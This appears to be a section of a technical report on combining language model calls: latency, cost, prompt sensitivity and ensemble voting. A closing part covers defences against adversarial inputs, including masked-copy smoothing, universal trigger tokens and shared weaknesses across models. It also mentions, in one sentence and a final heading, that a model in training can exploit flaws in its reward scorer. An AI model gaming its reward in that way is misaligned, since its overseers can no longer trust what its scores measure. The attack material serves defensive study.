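Systems whose members respond to one another take longer still. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) timed two forms of debate. On school mathematics problems, the first took a median of 12 seconds and the second 42. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the medians were 116 seconds for the first and 53 for the second, and 99.5% of the first form's debates ran to the limit of eight rounds.

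### Early answers and backup calls

A system can send three calls and use the first two answers. The response is then slow only if at least two calls are slow, which happens 0.7% of the time if each call independently has a 5% chance of being slow. Under the formula above, the average wait is 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.8 when waiting for all three answers, and slightly less than for a single call.

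When a system uses the first two of three answers to arrive, the loss of accuracy depends on what it does if they differ. If three independent members are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the first two disagree on 32% of questions. Picking one of their answers at random gives an accuracy of 80%, no better than a single member. If the system waits for the third answer only when the first two disagree, it matches the 89.6% accuracy of a three-member vote, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. About 5% of responses are then slow, the same as for a single call. This assumes that slow answers are as accurate as fast ones and that hard questions are no slower, which may not hold for reasoning models. The system also pays for any text the third call generates before it is cancelled.

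A backup call costs less than making several calls for every request. The system makes one call and repeats it only if no answer has arrived by a deadline. If the deadline is set so that 95% of calls meet it, for example, the system makes 5% more calls. Both calls then take longer than the deadline only 0.25% of the time, if delays are independent. Accuracy stays the same if the backup goes to the same model.

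Backup requests are an old technique in computer storage. *Predicting, Fast and Slow* (2026) compares them with a learned predictor of slow reads on solid-state drives. In all six tests, backups had a shorter delay at the 99.9th percentile, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, but the predictor had a lower average delay. Unlike a drive read, a call to a language model may be slow because the question needs a long answer, and a second call would then be slow too.

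A backup call also helps little when a queue delays every request. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) measured the wait for the first token in two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. In one overloaded vLLM test, the 95th percentile was only 1.7 times the median, but the median was 45.5 seconds. In an SGLang test the ratio was 17.7, which the study links to requests that occasionally block others. A second call is much more likely to get a fast response in that situation. Operators can also reduce the delays directly. In *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), a better rule for choosing which stored text to keep in the cache reduced the 90th-percentile wait on a 70-billion-parameter model from 17.8 seconds to 6.8.

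Users can also pay for speed. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast service on GPT-6.2 until the end of February 2027, so one Ultrafast call costs as much as a three-call vote at the standard rate. After that, the rate will rise to six times the standard.

### Running several open models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let an operator rent or buy hardware instead of paying per token. The hardware must first have enough memory to hold the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Three samples from it can share one copy, whereas three different models of that size need 420 gigabytes, plus working memory for each request.

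Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The number of active parameters mostly determines the amount of computation. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) pooled nine small open models and gained 2.0 points over the best member, which has about 3 billion parameters. Different versions of the pool activated between 14.4 and 22.2 billion parameters per question. A buyer should therefore compare such a pool with one larger model that needs the same computation, as well as with its best member.

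Hardware costs the same whether it is busy or idle. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) calculates that a small model on a graphics processor rented at $0.48 an hour costs $0.0020 per thousand decisions at full use and $0.0080 at a quarter of full use. The higher figure is about the price of the hosted service the small model was meant to undercut. A router that splits traffic evenly among four models, each on its own processor, could easily leave all four underused. In a voting ensemble, every query goes to every member, so the ensemble can handle queries only as fast as its slowest member. If the members can handle 100, 50 and 20 queries a minute, the ensemble handles 20 and the fastest member is idle four-fifths of the time.

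Providers of hosted models also limit requests and tokens per minute. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) cites Microsoft's default limits for GPT-4.1 of 1,000 requests and one million tokens a minute. A single call in the opening example uses 1,500 tokens, so the token limit allows about 666 questions a minute. An ensemble of three calls and a synthesiser uses 7,500 tokens per question, which reduces that to about 133. Spreading the members over several providers eases the constraint, since each provider has its own limits.

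Adding members also adds failures. If each of five members fails independently on 1% of queries, at least one answer is missing for 4.9% of queries, and the system needs a rule for voting without it. Some services fail much more often. In the medical test by Freyer and colleagues, GLM-5 needed 319 repeat calls for 1,273 questions. The repeats raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 95.0%, a larger gain than most ensembles provide.

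### Preparation, and doing it again

A plain vote needs no training. Most of the more elaborate methods do:

- Separately trained members each need their own training run, so five members cost about five times as much to train as one.
- A router needs a record of which models answered which questions correctly.
- A ranker, which orders candidate answers, needs examples of better and worse ones.
- A fusion model, which is a synthesiser trained for the job, needs sets of candidates together with good final answers.

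Model calls are often a small part of the cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 for twelve models' answers to 3,076 questions, the kind of data used to train a router. Their questions came with official answers. Paying an expert $2 to write each of those answers would have cost about $6,150, a hundred times as much as the calls.

Searching for good prompts also requires labelled questions. Trying 50 prompts on 300 questions takes 15,000 calls, or $150 at one cent each. The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another, so repeating the search for each of three models could cost $450. A preparation cost of P, spread over Q queries, adds P/Q to each. A $6,000 router adds 60 cents per query over 10,000 queries, which is too much when a call costs one cent, but only 0.06 cents per query over ten million.

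The labels can be reused when a new model appears, but a router can use that model only after the model has answered the questions and the router has been retrained. In the medical study, that set of answers cost between $0.16 and $20.03 per model. Routing decisions also become outdated when prices change. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, so a router tuned to the old price may choose the newer model too rarely. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on the customer's own data, to new users, so new customers who want specially trained members need another option, such as open-weight models.

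Li and Li analyse how well an operator can keep up with new models when only a few can be live at once. Trying an unknown model may mean removing a proven one until the next update. Frequent updates find good new models sooner but require more learning about the models on trial. With the best balance, the total performance lost grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of queries and the loss is measured against an operator who knew every model's quality in advance. The average loss per query therefore halves when the number of queries grows eightfold. Li and Li also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, so services with little traffic lose the most performance per query while keeping up with new models.

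### Paying once: distillation and merging

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's answers. Suppose the four-call ensemble from the start of this section answers 100,000 practice questions for $4,375, and the student then costs $0.010 per query, compared with $0.044 for the ensemble. The savings cover the cost of the practice answers after about 130,000 queries, and it takes further queries to cover the cost of training the student. The student can also learn from the members' vote shares, which distinguish questions on which the members split 60 to 40 from those on which they all agreed.

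Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested distillation in 2015 with ten speech-recognition networks. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and one network distilled from the ten 60.8%. The distilled network kept most of the gain and took a tenth of the computation to run. But a single distilled model leaves no other members' answers to compare with its own, and no backup if its provider goes offline.

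The calculation also assumes that the alternatives stay the same price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, estimate that the lowest cost of a correct answer on one set of competition mathematics problems halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025. On a harder set, halving took 7.1 months. If prices keep falling at anything like that speed, a student that takes a year to pay for itself may be undercut by a newer model before then.

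Weight merging, which in its simplest form averages the models' parameters, doesn't even need practice answers. The models must have the same design, and simple averaging usually works only if they started from the same trained model. This is because two networks can produce identical outputs with their units in a different order, and averaging them then blends units that do different jobs, losing what each did. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point usually keep their units in matching places. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged a selection of image classifiers made this way and beat the best single one by less than a percentage point on ImageNet, a standard image test. The speech and image networks were much smaller than current language models, which might keep a larger or smaller share of the gain. Merging also needs access to the parameters, which rules out closed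 models such as Claude and GPT-6.

### Cost per correct answer and marginal gain

Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass as the average cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. A one-cent call that is right 80% of the time costs 1.25 cents per correct answer. A majority vote of three such calls, if they are independent, is right 89.6% of the time and costs 3.35 cents per correct answer.

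Voting over several samples from one model hardly ever lowers the cost per correct answer. Erol and colleagues tried votes of three and four samples on six datasets, and none reduced the lowest available cost of a correct answer. Voting cannot reduce this cost when every sample costs the same. A vote over k samples can be right only if at least one of them is, and the probability of that is at most k times the probability for one sample, so accuracy rises at most k times while the cost rises exactly k times. Cost per correct answer is most useful when a system can recognise success cheaply, for instance by running a program's tests, and try again after a failure. When nobody can tell which answers are wrong, the cost of each additional correct answer is a more useful measure.

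Nananukul and Kejriwal's figures allow this calculation. The last column divides the extra cost by the extra correct answers, compared with the row above.

| Option | Accuracy | Cost for 3,076 questions | Cost per 1,000 correct | Each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.8% | $0.84 | $0.32 | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (best single model) | 88.3% | $5.92 | $2.18 | $0.11 |
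| Best committee of four | 89.4% | about $18 | about $6.70 | about $0.37 |
| All twelve models | 88.0% | $60.60 | about $22 | none gained |

A correct answer costs a fraction of a cent on average, but each additional correct answer from the committee costs about 37 cents. That may still be worth paying if a wrong answer costs a dollar. The true cost is probably higher, because the study chose this committee after seeing the results.

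The marginal gain of a member is the ensemble's accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it. Franklin and Jain (2026), in *The Universe of Universes*, suggest tracking this gain as an ensemble grows and watching for the size at which it turns negative, though they have tested the idea only in simulation. In a simple vote, it makes sense to add two members at a time to avoid ties. Even under ideal conditions, the gain shrinks as the ensemble grows, while the cost of each member stays the same. Suppose the members are independent, are each right 80% of the time, and cost one cent per call. Each extra correct answer then costs 21 cents when the ensemble grows from one member to three, 43 cents from three to five, and 81 cents from five to seven.

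Gains in practice are less regular. On *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best single model scored 90.0%, and so did a vote of the top three. Votes of the top five and top seven both scored 91.1%. Stopping when the first two added models brought no gain would have missed the later improvement, but that improvement amounts to only about four questions and could be luck.

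## Do several prompts to one model make its answers more reliable?

People word the same request differently, and a model may answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly. The value of a prompt ensemble depends on how much these harmless differences affect the model's answers (wordings designed by an attacker are a separate problem), and on whether one good prompt would work just as well.

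### How much does wording matter?

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, asked the open model Llama 3.1 which actor known for playing Newman in *Seinfeld* also stars in *The Exes*. It correctly named Wayne Knight, but when they reworded the question slightly, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". They also asked for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. When they changed "city" to "geographical location", the model answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum. This error is less serious because the new wording no longer specifies a city.

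Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care to preserve each question's meaning when rewording it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks removed any that asked for something different. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and confirmed that 92% to 98% matched in meaning. Thirteen models, each at its most predictable setting, then answered questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away.

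Results on individual questions varied much more than overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of questions in the original wording, and its majority result across all wordings was right on 38.4%. The two results differed on 13.9% of questions, but the gains and losses happened to nearly cancel out. For some models, the two results differed on as many as 23% of questions. Wording may not explain all of these differences, since a model at temperature zero can give different answers even to identical prompts.

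Newer models differ widely in how often their answers change when a prompt is reworded. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions about medical records, such as which type of multiple sclerosis a doctor had noted. They reworded each prompt three times and measured how often the answer changed. With prompts tuned for accuracy, it changed 7% to 9% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 31% for Llama-4 Maverick and 17% to 45% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task. Each task had only 50 records, and the researchers work for a company that sells a system for this kind of work.

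A second healthcare study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), is weaker evidence. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. The models are old, the drop amounts to about five questions per model, and some of the changes altered the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

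Other recent tests found that rewording prompts had little effect on average results. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), 262 reworded prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in how often four models chose to attend to a living subject before an object. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording part of a forecasting system's instructions changed its accuracy by between −1.95 and +1.71 points. In both tests, answers to individual questions could still have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average.

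Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded how the model's score for the right answer changed, which shows how much each combination contributes. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" suggest a beginner only when they appear together. They then altered prompt details such as capital letters and separators, and measured how much the important contributions changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (every contribution reversed or vanished).

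The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. These scores don't measure swings in accuracy, and many contributions changed even when the answer stayed the same. The scores are more useful for comparing models. Models were steadier if they were larger, had further training on instructions, or used all their parameters for every token. Putting worked examples in the prompt also helped, and for most models the first example helped most. A user worried about wording can therefore try adding an example before paying for several calls.

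### How much of it comes from the marking?

Some reported sensitivity to the prompt comes from faults in the test. For example, if one version of a prompt numbers the options instead of lettering them, a model may correctly answer "(2)", but a program that looks for "B" will mark it wrong.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first was rigid scoring, which either compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options or extracted its answer with fixed rules. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the answer meant the same as the official one.

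On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when fixed rules marked the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. But a judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the fixed rules could recognise equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, and both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96.

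*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related problem in tests that compare the probabilities of written-out options, where an option's phrasing affects its score. Trying several phrasings of each option and keeping the best narrowed the score gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC tests.

Some sensitivity remains even with better marking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation for the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, produced by one model answering 50 questions with all 12 templates. All 12 answers received the same mark on 88% of the SimpleQA questions, but only 52% of the GPQA questions and 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks. Like Faghih and colleagues, they found that a model's total score can stay steady even when its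 answers to individual questions change.

### Building a prompt ensemble

Building a prompt ensemble means writing variants of a prompt, choosing some, running them in parallel and combining the answers. The variants may reword the question, suggest different approaches or show different worked examples. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) used different examples for each of five members and took the median of their predictions. The predictions were more accurate when all five agreed, so users can also treat disagreement as a sign that an answer needs checking.

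*Dipper* (Hu, Lau and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process. It starts with seven instructions, such as "Answer this question as a scientist would", and uses GPT-4o to write 200 more. The model that will form the ensemble then answers 20 questions with known answers under each instruction, to estimate that instruction's accuracy.

The next step measures how much a set of instructions differ in meaning. A separate language model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that acts as an arrow of length one, so that instructions with similar meanings point in similar directions. Two arrows span a parallelogram, which is thin when they nearly coincide. If c is the similarity of the two (the cosine of the angle between them), the squared area is 1 − c². For larger sets, the determinant of the table of pairwise similarities, S, gives the squared volume. DIPPER scores a set by

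log det(S) + α × (sum of the estimated accuracies)

where α sets the weight of accuracy against variety. Suppose two instructions are each 60% accurate and have a similarity of 0.9. The determinant is 0.19 and its logarithm −1.66. Replacing one with an instruction that is 50% accurate but has a similarity of only 0.5 raises the logarithm to −0.29 and lowers the sum of accuracies from 1.2 to 1.1. The replacement improves the score unless α is above about 13.7.

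DIPPER starts with the most accurate instruction and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the score most. This avoids comparing all of the roughly 2.5 billion ways to choose five instructions from 200. DIPPER then runs the chosen instructions in parallel and returns the most common answer.

Both parts of the score are rough. Two very different instructions may still lead a model to the same mistake, although Hu and colleagues found that sets with higher scores tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of up to 0.8 on MATH. The accuracy estimates are noisier, and the highest ones are likely to be much too high because of luck (the winner's curse). If all 200 instructions were really 50% accurate and their results were independent, the best would typically score about 80% on 20 questions.

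### DIPPER against repeated sampling

In the simplest comparison, Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, answered each MATH problem seven times, with the final answer chosen by vote. Accuracy was 55.76% when the seven calls had no special instruction and 57.31% when each call used a different one of the seven original instructions. On a test of about 500 problems, that is a difference of seven or eight correct answers.

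Only about half of that gain came from mixing different instructions. When Hu and colleagues repeated a single instruction seven times, the score averaged 56.55% across the seven instructions. Better instructions therefore added 0.79 points, and mixing them added another 0.76. A user who knew which instruction was best could repeat that one and score at least the 56.55% average.

The full method did better with more calls. These are its results on MATH with two small models from the Qwen3 family:

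| Members of the vote | Qwen3-0.6B, 3 calls | Qwen3-0.6B, 9 calls | Qwen3-1.7B, 3 calls | Qwen3-1.7B, 9 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 42.2% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 51.7% |
| Most accurate instructions | 43.0% | 47.8% | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Accurate and varied (DIPPER) | 43.0% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 54.5% |

With nine calls, DIPPER beat repeated sampling by 3.8 and 2.8 points. Much of the improvement came from choosing accurate instructions. Using varied instructions added about 1.5 points with nine calls and almost nothing with three. With five calls to the larger model, the most accurate instructions did slightly better than the varied set.

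DIPPER also did worse than repeated sampling in some tests. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted words, it scored 38.8% with three DIPPER prompts and 42.1% with the same prompt three times. With nine calls, DIPPER scored higher, at 50.0% against 46.0%. The gains were small on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model already answered well. All these models are small, and the main experiments limited each answer to 512 tokens, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

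### When variety helps

Using different prompts helps most when there is a way to recognise a right answer, such as running a program's tests. Suppose prompt X has a 0.4 probability of solving each problem in half of a set on any attempt and never solves the others, while prompt Y has the same probability of solving each of the others but never solves the first half. Each prompt is right on 20% of attempts across the whole set. Ten attempts per problem with X produce at least one right answer on 49.7% of the problems, and further attempts cannot raise this above 50%. Five attempts with each prompt produce at least one right answer on 92.2% of the problems.

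Mixing the prompts can make a vote less accurate in the same situation. Suppose both prompts also give the same wrong answer 30% of the time on every problem, and their other wrong answers are scattered. A large vote with X alone is right on the half of the problems where the right answer gets 40% of the votes. With the prompts mixed, the right answer gets only 20% of the votes on every problem, so it always loses to the wrong answer that gets 30%.

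According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vote over a very large number of answers picks the right one only if it is the most likely answer, while a perfect checker can find the right answer as long as the model has some chance of producing it.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 programs for each task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. With the same prompt every time, at least one program was correct on 82.1% of the tasks. Adding varied advice on how to solve the problem raised this to 89.9%. Giving the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", resulted in only 82.6%, and adding lines from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* resulted in 81.6%.

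The additions have to be relevant and do more than repeat the question. When the researchers compared five kinds, ideas for solving the specific problem worked best. Rewordings of the question helped less, and exact repetitions or unrelated ideas about baking didn't help or did harm. Using more distinct ideas helped, as did having a stronger model suggest them.

These are all gains in the oracle score, which lucky guesses inflate on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, more varied prompts raised the oracle score from 78.5% to 87.0%, but 100 random guesses would score nearly 100%. When GPT-4o-mini rated its own answers to mathematics problems, the study still counted a success if any of the ten highest-rated answers was right. Neither result measures how often a single final answer would be correct.

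When Wang and colleagues took a majority vote on MATH instead, varied prompts did not consistently improve on repeated sampling. DIPPER did improve the accuracy of majority votes on the same benchmark, perhaps because it first tested its instructions for accuracy. But the two studies also used different models, so we can't tell from these results whether that screening made the difference.

### Steadier answers and better answers

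A prompt ensemble can make accuracy depend less on how one prompt is worded, and can raise it above that of a typical prompt, but it may still be less accurate than the best prompt. In the earlier 100-question example, A, B and C scored 90, 70 and 68, and their majority vote scored 80. If they were three prompts to one model instead of three models, the vote would beat two of the prompts but not the best one.

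A prompt picked at random might score 68, whereas the vote always scores 80. Voting gains 12 points for a user who would have chosen prompt C, but a user who would have chosen prompt A loses 10 points and pays three times as much.

The mathematics results of Faghih and colleagues follow this pattern. Averaged over their 13 models, a majority vote across wordings on GSM8K beat the average wording by 3.9 points but scored 1.3 points below the original wording. Over GSM8K and MATH together, the vote beat the original wording in 3 of 26 comparisons and lost in 22. The original wordings may have had an unfair advantage, because the models could have seen these well-known questions in training. Models won't have seen a user's own question, so the gain over the average wording is probably the better guide to what a vote would add in practice.

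Faghih and colleagues also tried a cheaper approach, in which the model rewords the question several times and then answers it, all in one call. On SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models, but so did the share of wrong ones, because most models became less likely to decline to answer. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 percentage points in right answers with almost no change in wrong ones.

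### Can the best prompt be found beforehand?

Large differences between prompts are easy to find. In the same example, a test on 20 questions would put A ahead of B about 93% of the time, and a test on 100 questions almost always would. Prompts that differ by one or two points take many more questions to tell apart, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy only by that much.

The search for the best prompt template usually has to be repeated for each model and task. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed in accuracy by about 10 points. The best template varied between models and, for most models, between subjects.

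Testing every prompt equally wastes model calls on poor ones. A better method tests all the prompts on a few questions, drops the worst and uses the remaining calls to test the others. Polo and colleagues combined this method with a statistical model that predicts the results of tests that weren't run. The prompts they chose this way came closer to the best available than those chosen by an earlier method.

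It is much harder to predict which wording will work for a particular question. Razavi and colleagues collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each and tried to predict whether a model would answer each version correctly. On the simpler of two question sets, the best method was right about 66% of the time. When Llama had to predict its own success, it predicted a correct answer nearly every time. On the harder set, the best method was right 71% of the time, but judging from the published figures, always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time.

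The most accurate prompt may also be sensitive to rewording, which matters if other people will edit it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found prompts with similar accuracy whose answers changed at very different rates after rewording. They then searched for better prompts using a score that weighted accuracy and stability equally. In eight of nine tests, the resulting prompts were more stable than those from a search for accuracy alone. For Llama-4 Maverick, the rate at which answers changed on one yes-or-no task fell from 31% to 4%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. Stability alone is a poor goal, since a prompt that makes the model always answer "yes" would be perfectly stable.

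The same trial data can serve either a single prompt or an ensemble. At one cent per call, testing 200 instructions on 20 questions costs $40, and the costs then differ as follows:

| Option | Preparation | Each query |
|---|---|---|
| Three untested rewordings | none | $0.03 |
| Best instruction, one call | $40 | $0.01 |
| Best instruction, nine calls and a vote | $40 | $0.09 |
| Nine DIPPER instructions and a vote | $40 | $0.09 |

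These figures exclude the work of writing the instructions and labelling the 20 questions. Searching for a stable prompt takes more calls, because testing one prompt and three rewordings of it on 50 records requires 200 calls. The two nine-call options cost the same, so a buyer can try both on a few hundred new questions and keep the better one.

### Scoring a model over many prompts

Prompt wording also affects comparisons between models. A benchmark that uses one template may favour whichever model that template happens to suit. Multi-prompt evaluation instead measures the distribution of scores over many templates. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get.

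Measuring the distribution directly is expensive. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates require 1.4 million calls, or $14,000 at one cent each. The method of Polo and colleagues, PromptEval, makes only a small share of these calls and estimates the other results. It picks combinations of template and question so that each template, and each question, appears about equally often. It then gives every template a quality θ and every question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the observed results, and estimates the probability of a right answer as

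1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

For example, a template with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. PromptEval keeps the observed results, fills in the missing ones with these probabilities, and averages all of them for each template. More elaborate versions estimate a template's quality partly from its wording or punctuation, so results from similar templates inform the estimate.

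On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary evaluations, which is 28,000 calls, or $280. The median takes the fewest calls to estimate, and the extremes take more. PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template helps on every question, so it cannot show that one template works better for algebra and another for history. Marking errors also distort its estimates, and if the marking is rigid, the lowest scores may reflect answers in an unexpected format.

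Someone who needs only the average over templates can pick a template at random for each question. This takes 14,000 calls, or $140, the same as an ordinary evaluation with one template, but it doesn't show how much results vary between templates.

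## Does combining protect against attacks, gamed rewards and outages?

The rewordings in the previous section were harmless. An attacker looks for the wording that does the most damage. Similarly, a language model in training can end up producing answers that exploit flaws in the model that scores them. In an outage, no answer arrives. Combining several models or prompts works differently against each of these problems.

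### Voting over masked copies

Some attacks change a few words of a text so that a model misclassifies it. Smoothing defends against this by making many copies of the text and hiding a random selection of words in each, so that a changed word cannot affect the copies where it is hidden. It then classifies every copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose a film review has 20 words and each copy hides 14 of them. Each word then appears in 30% of the copies, so replacing one word can lower the winning answer's share of the vote by at most 30 percentage points. If 85% of the copies come out as "positive", at least 55% still will after any one-word replacement, so the result cannot change. This guarantee, called a certificate of robustness, also covers replacements that no attacker has tried. It does not cover two replaced words, because at least one of them appears in 52% of the copies,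 enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Hiding 16 words lowers that share to 37%, so a vote of at least 87% would be safe against two replacements, but the model would have only four words to read in each copy.

A certified answer is guaranteed to stay the same if no more than a fixed number of words change, but it may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs whose answer is both correct and certified. The guarantee does not cover a long instruction planted in a web page, because that adds too many words. It also holds only with high probability, because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies.

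Universal triggers are harder to defend against. These are short token sequences that push a model towards a wrong answer on almost any input. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang et al., 2024) assumes that a trigger works if even one of its tokens stays visible. If each token has a probability p of being hidden, all r tokens of a trigger are hidden in a share pʳ of the copies. For that share to exceed half, p must be above 0.5 for a one-token trigger and above 0.71 for a two-token trigger. Hiding so much text lowers accuracy, so Lou and colleagues searched for prompts that still work on heavily masked text and took a vote among five of them.

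The test used RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, on short film reviews with 70% of the words hidden. The table shows the results against one universal trigger.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 91.9% | 53.8% |
| Masking, ordinary prompt | 70.5% | 85.3% | 56.8% |
| Masking, one prompt from a simple search | 81.9% | 47.3% | 76.8% |
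| Masking, one prompt from the full search | 84.9% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| Masking, vote of five prompts | 85.7% | 50.6% | 73.0% |

The study gives a different figure elsewhere for the ordinary prompt's accuracy without an attack, 80.9%, so that accuracy is uncertain. Most of the protection came from finding better prompts. The vote beat the single prompt from the full search on all three measures, but the prompt from the simple search resisted the trigger better than the vote. On news articles and business reviews, the vote lowered attack success by less than one point compared with a single prompt from the full search.

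Lou and colleagues also compared one prompt with an ensemble of five, using the same total number of model runs. Certified accuracy was 54.5% for one prompt with 5,000 masked copies and 58.1% for five prompts with 1,000 copies each, a gain of 3.6 points. Even with the ensemble, about four inputs in ten lacked a correct, certified answer.

Defending an answer without certifying it takes fewer copies, perhaps 50 to 100 per prompt. With five prompts, that is 250 to 500 calls, or $2.50 to $5 per answer at one cent per call. Making that many calls is affordable with a small classifier but rarely with a large model.

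When the input is merely corrupted, correcting it first may be cheaper than combining several models or prompts. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a model repair each question and then answer it under an instruction tailored to repaired questions. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems was 84.3% with clean questions. Scrambled letters lowered it to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 82.2%. Irrelevant facts lowered it to 58.9%, and the repair raised it to 74.0%. The method needs only two calls per question once its instructions are ready. However, the tests used an older generation of models and did not include a vote with the same budget.

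### A prompt ensemble on encrypted text

*SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the user's text private in a prompt ensemble by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The user puts the same text into several prompts and encrypts them. The server runs the model on each prompt, adds up the scores for every possible answer and returns the highest-scoring answer, still encrypted.

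Finding the highest score is the difficult step, because this form of encryption supports addition and multiplication but not direct comparison. SecPE approximates each comparison with polynomials. An earlier method needed 257 of these operations for 256 scores. SecPE needs nine, because it compares many pairs at once and keeps the larger score from each pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested SecPE on six language tasks and on misleading versions of the same tasks. On the misleading versions it averaged 56.7, against 50.9 for a single encrypted prompt. On the ordinary versions it averaged 77.9, about three points less than the single prompt. Results varied a lot between tasks. On misleading pairs of questions, the score rose from 46.1 to 59.3, but on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 58.2 to 53.2. The two systems also used different training methods, so the number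 of prompts may not explain the whole difference.

Encryption lowered the ensemble's accuracy by only about 1.5 points on the ordinary tasks and half a point on the misleading ones. The extra running time over encrypted inference without an ensemble is given as 2.5% in the paper's summary but 3.8% in its results section. Encrypted inference is very slow even without an ensemble. In one timing test, finding the highest score took 891 seconds, down from 2,060 with the earlier method.

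### Why one input can mislead several models

An input that misleads one model can also mislead the others in a mixed pool, so combining different models is not necessarily safer than giving one model several prompts. Misleading inputs often exploit an association that a model has learned, such as a link between certain words and favourable reviews, and models that learn from similar text pick up many of the same associations.

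The misleading tasks in the SecPE study, for example, come from a published collection, so nobody had tailored them to the model that Zhang and colleagues trained. That model's accuracy on film reviews with a single unencrypted prompt still fell from 94.0% to 54.1%.

A more recent paper, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), examines ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Judges from four laboratories marked short factual answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. An attacker who found such a shared weakness could mislead most of the panel with one input.

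Even if the models share no weaknesses, voting helps only against attacks that usually fail against each model. If an attack usually fools each model, the vote is wrong more often than a single model would be. Voting makes no difference when an attack fools either all of the models or none of them.

### Reward models that a language model can exploit

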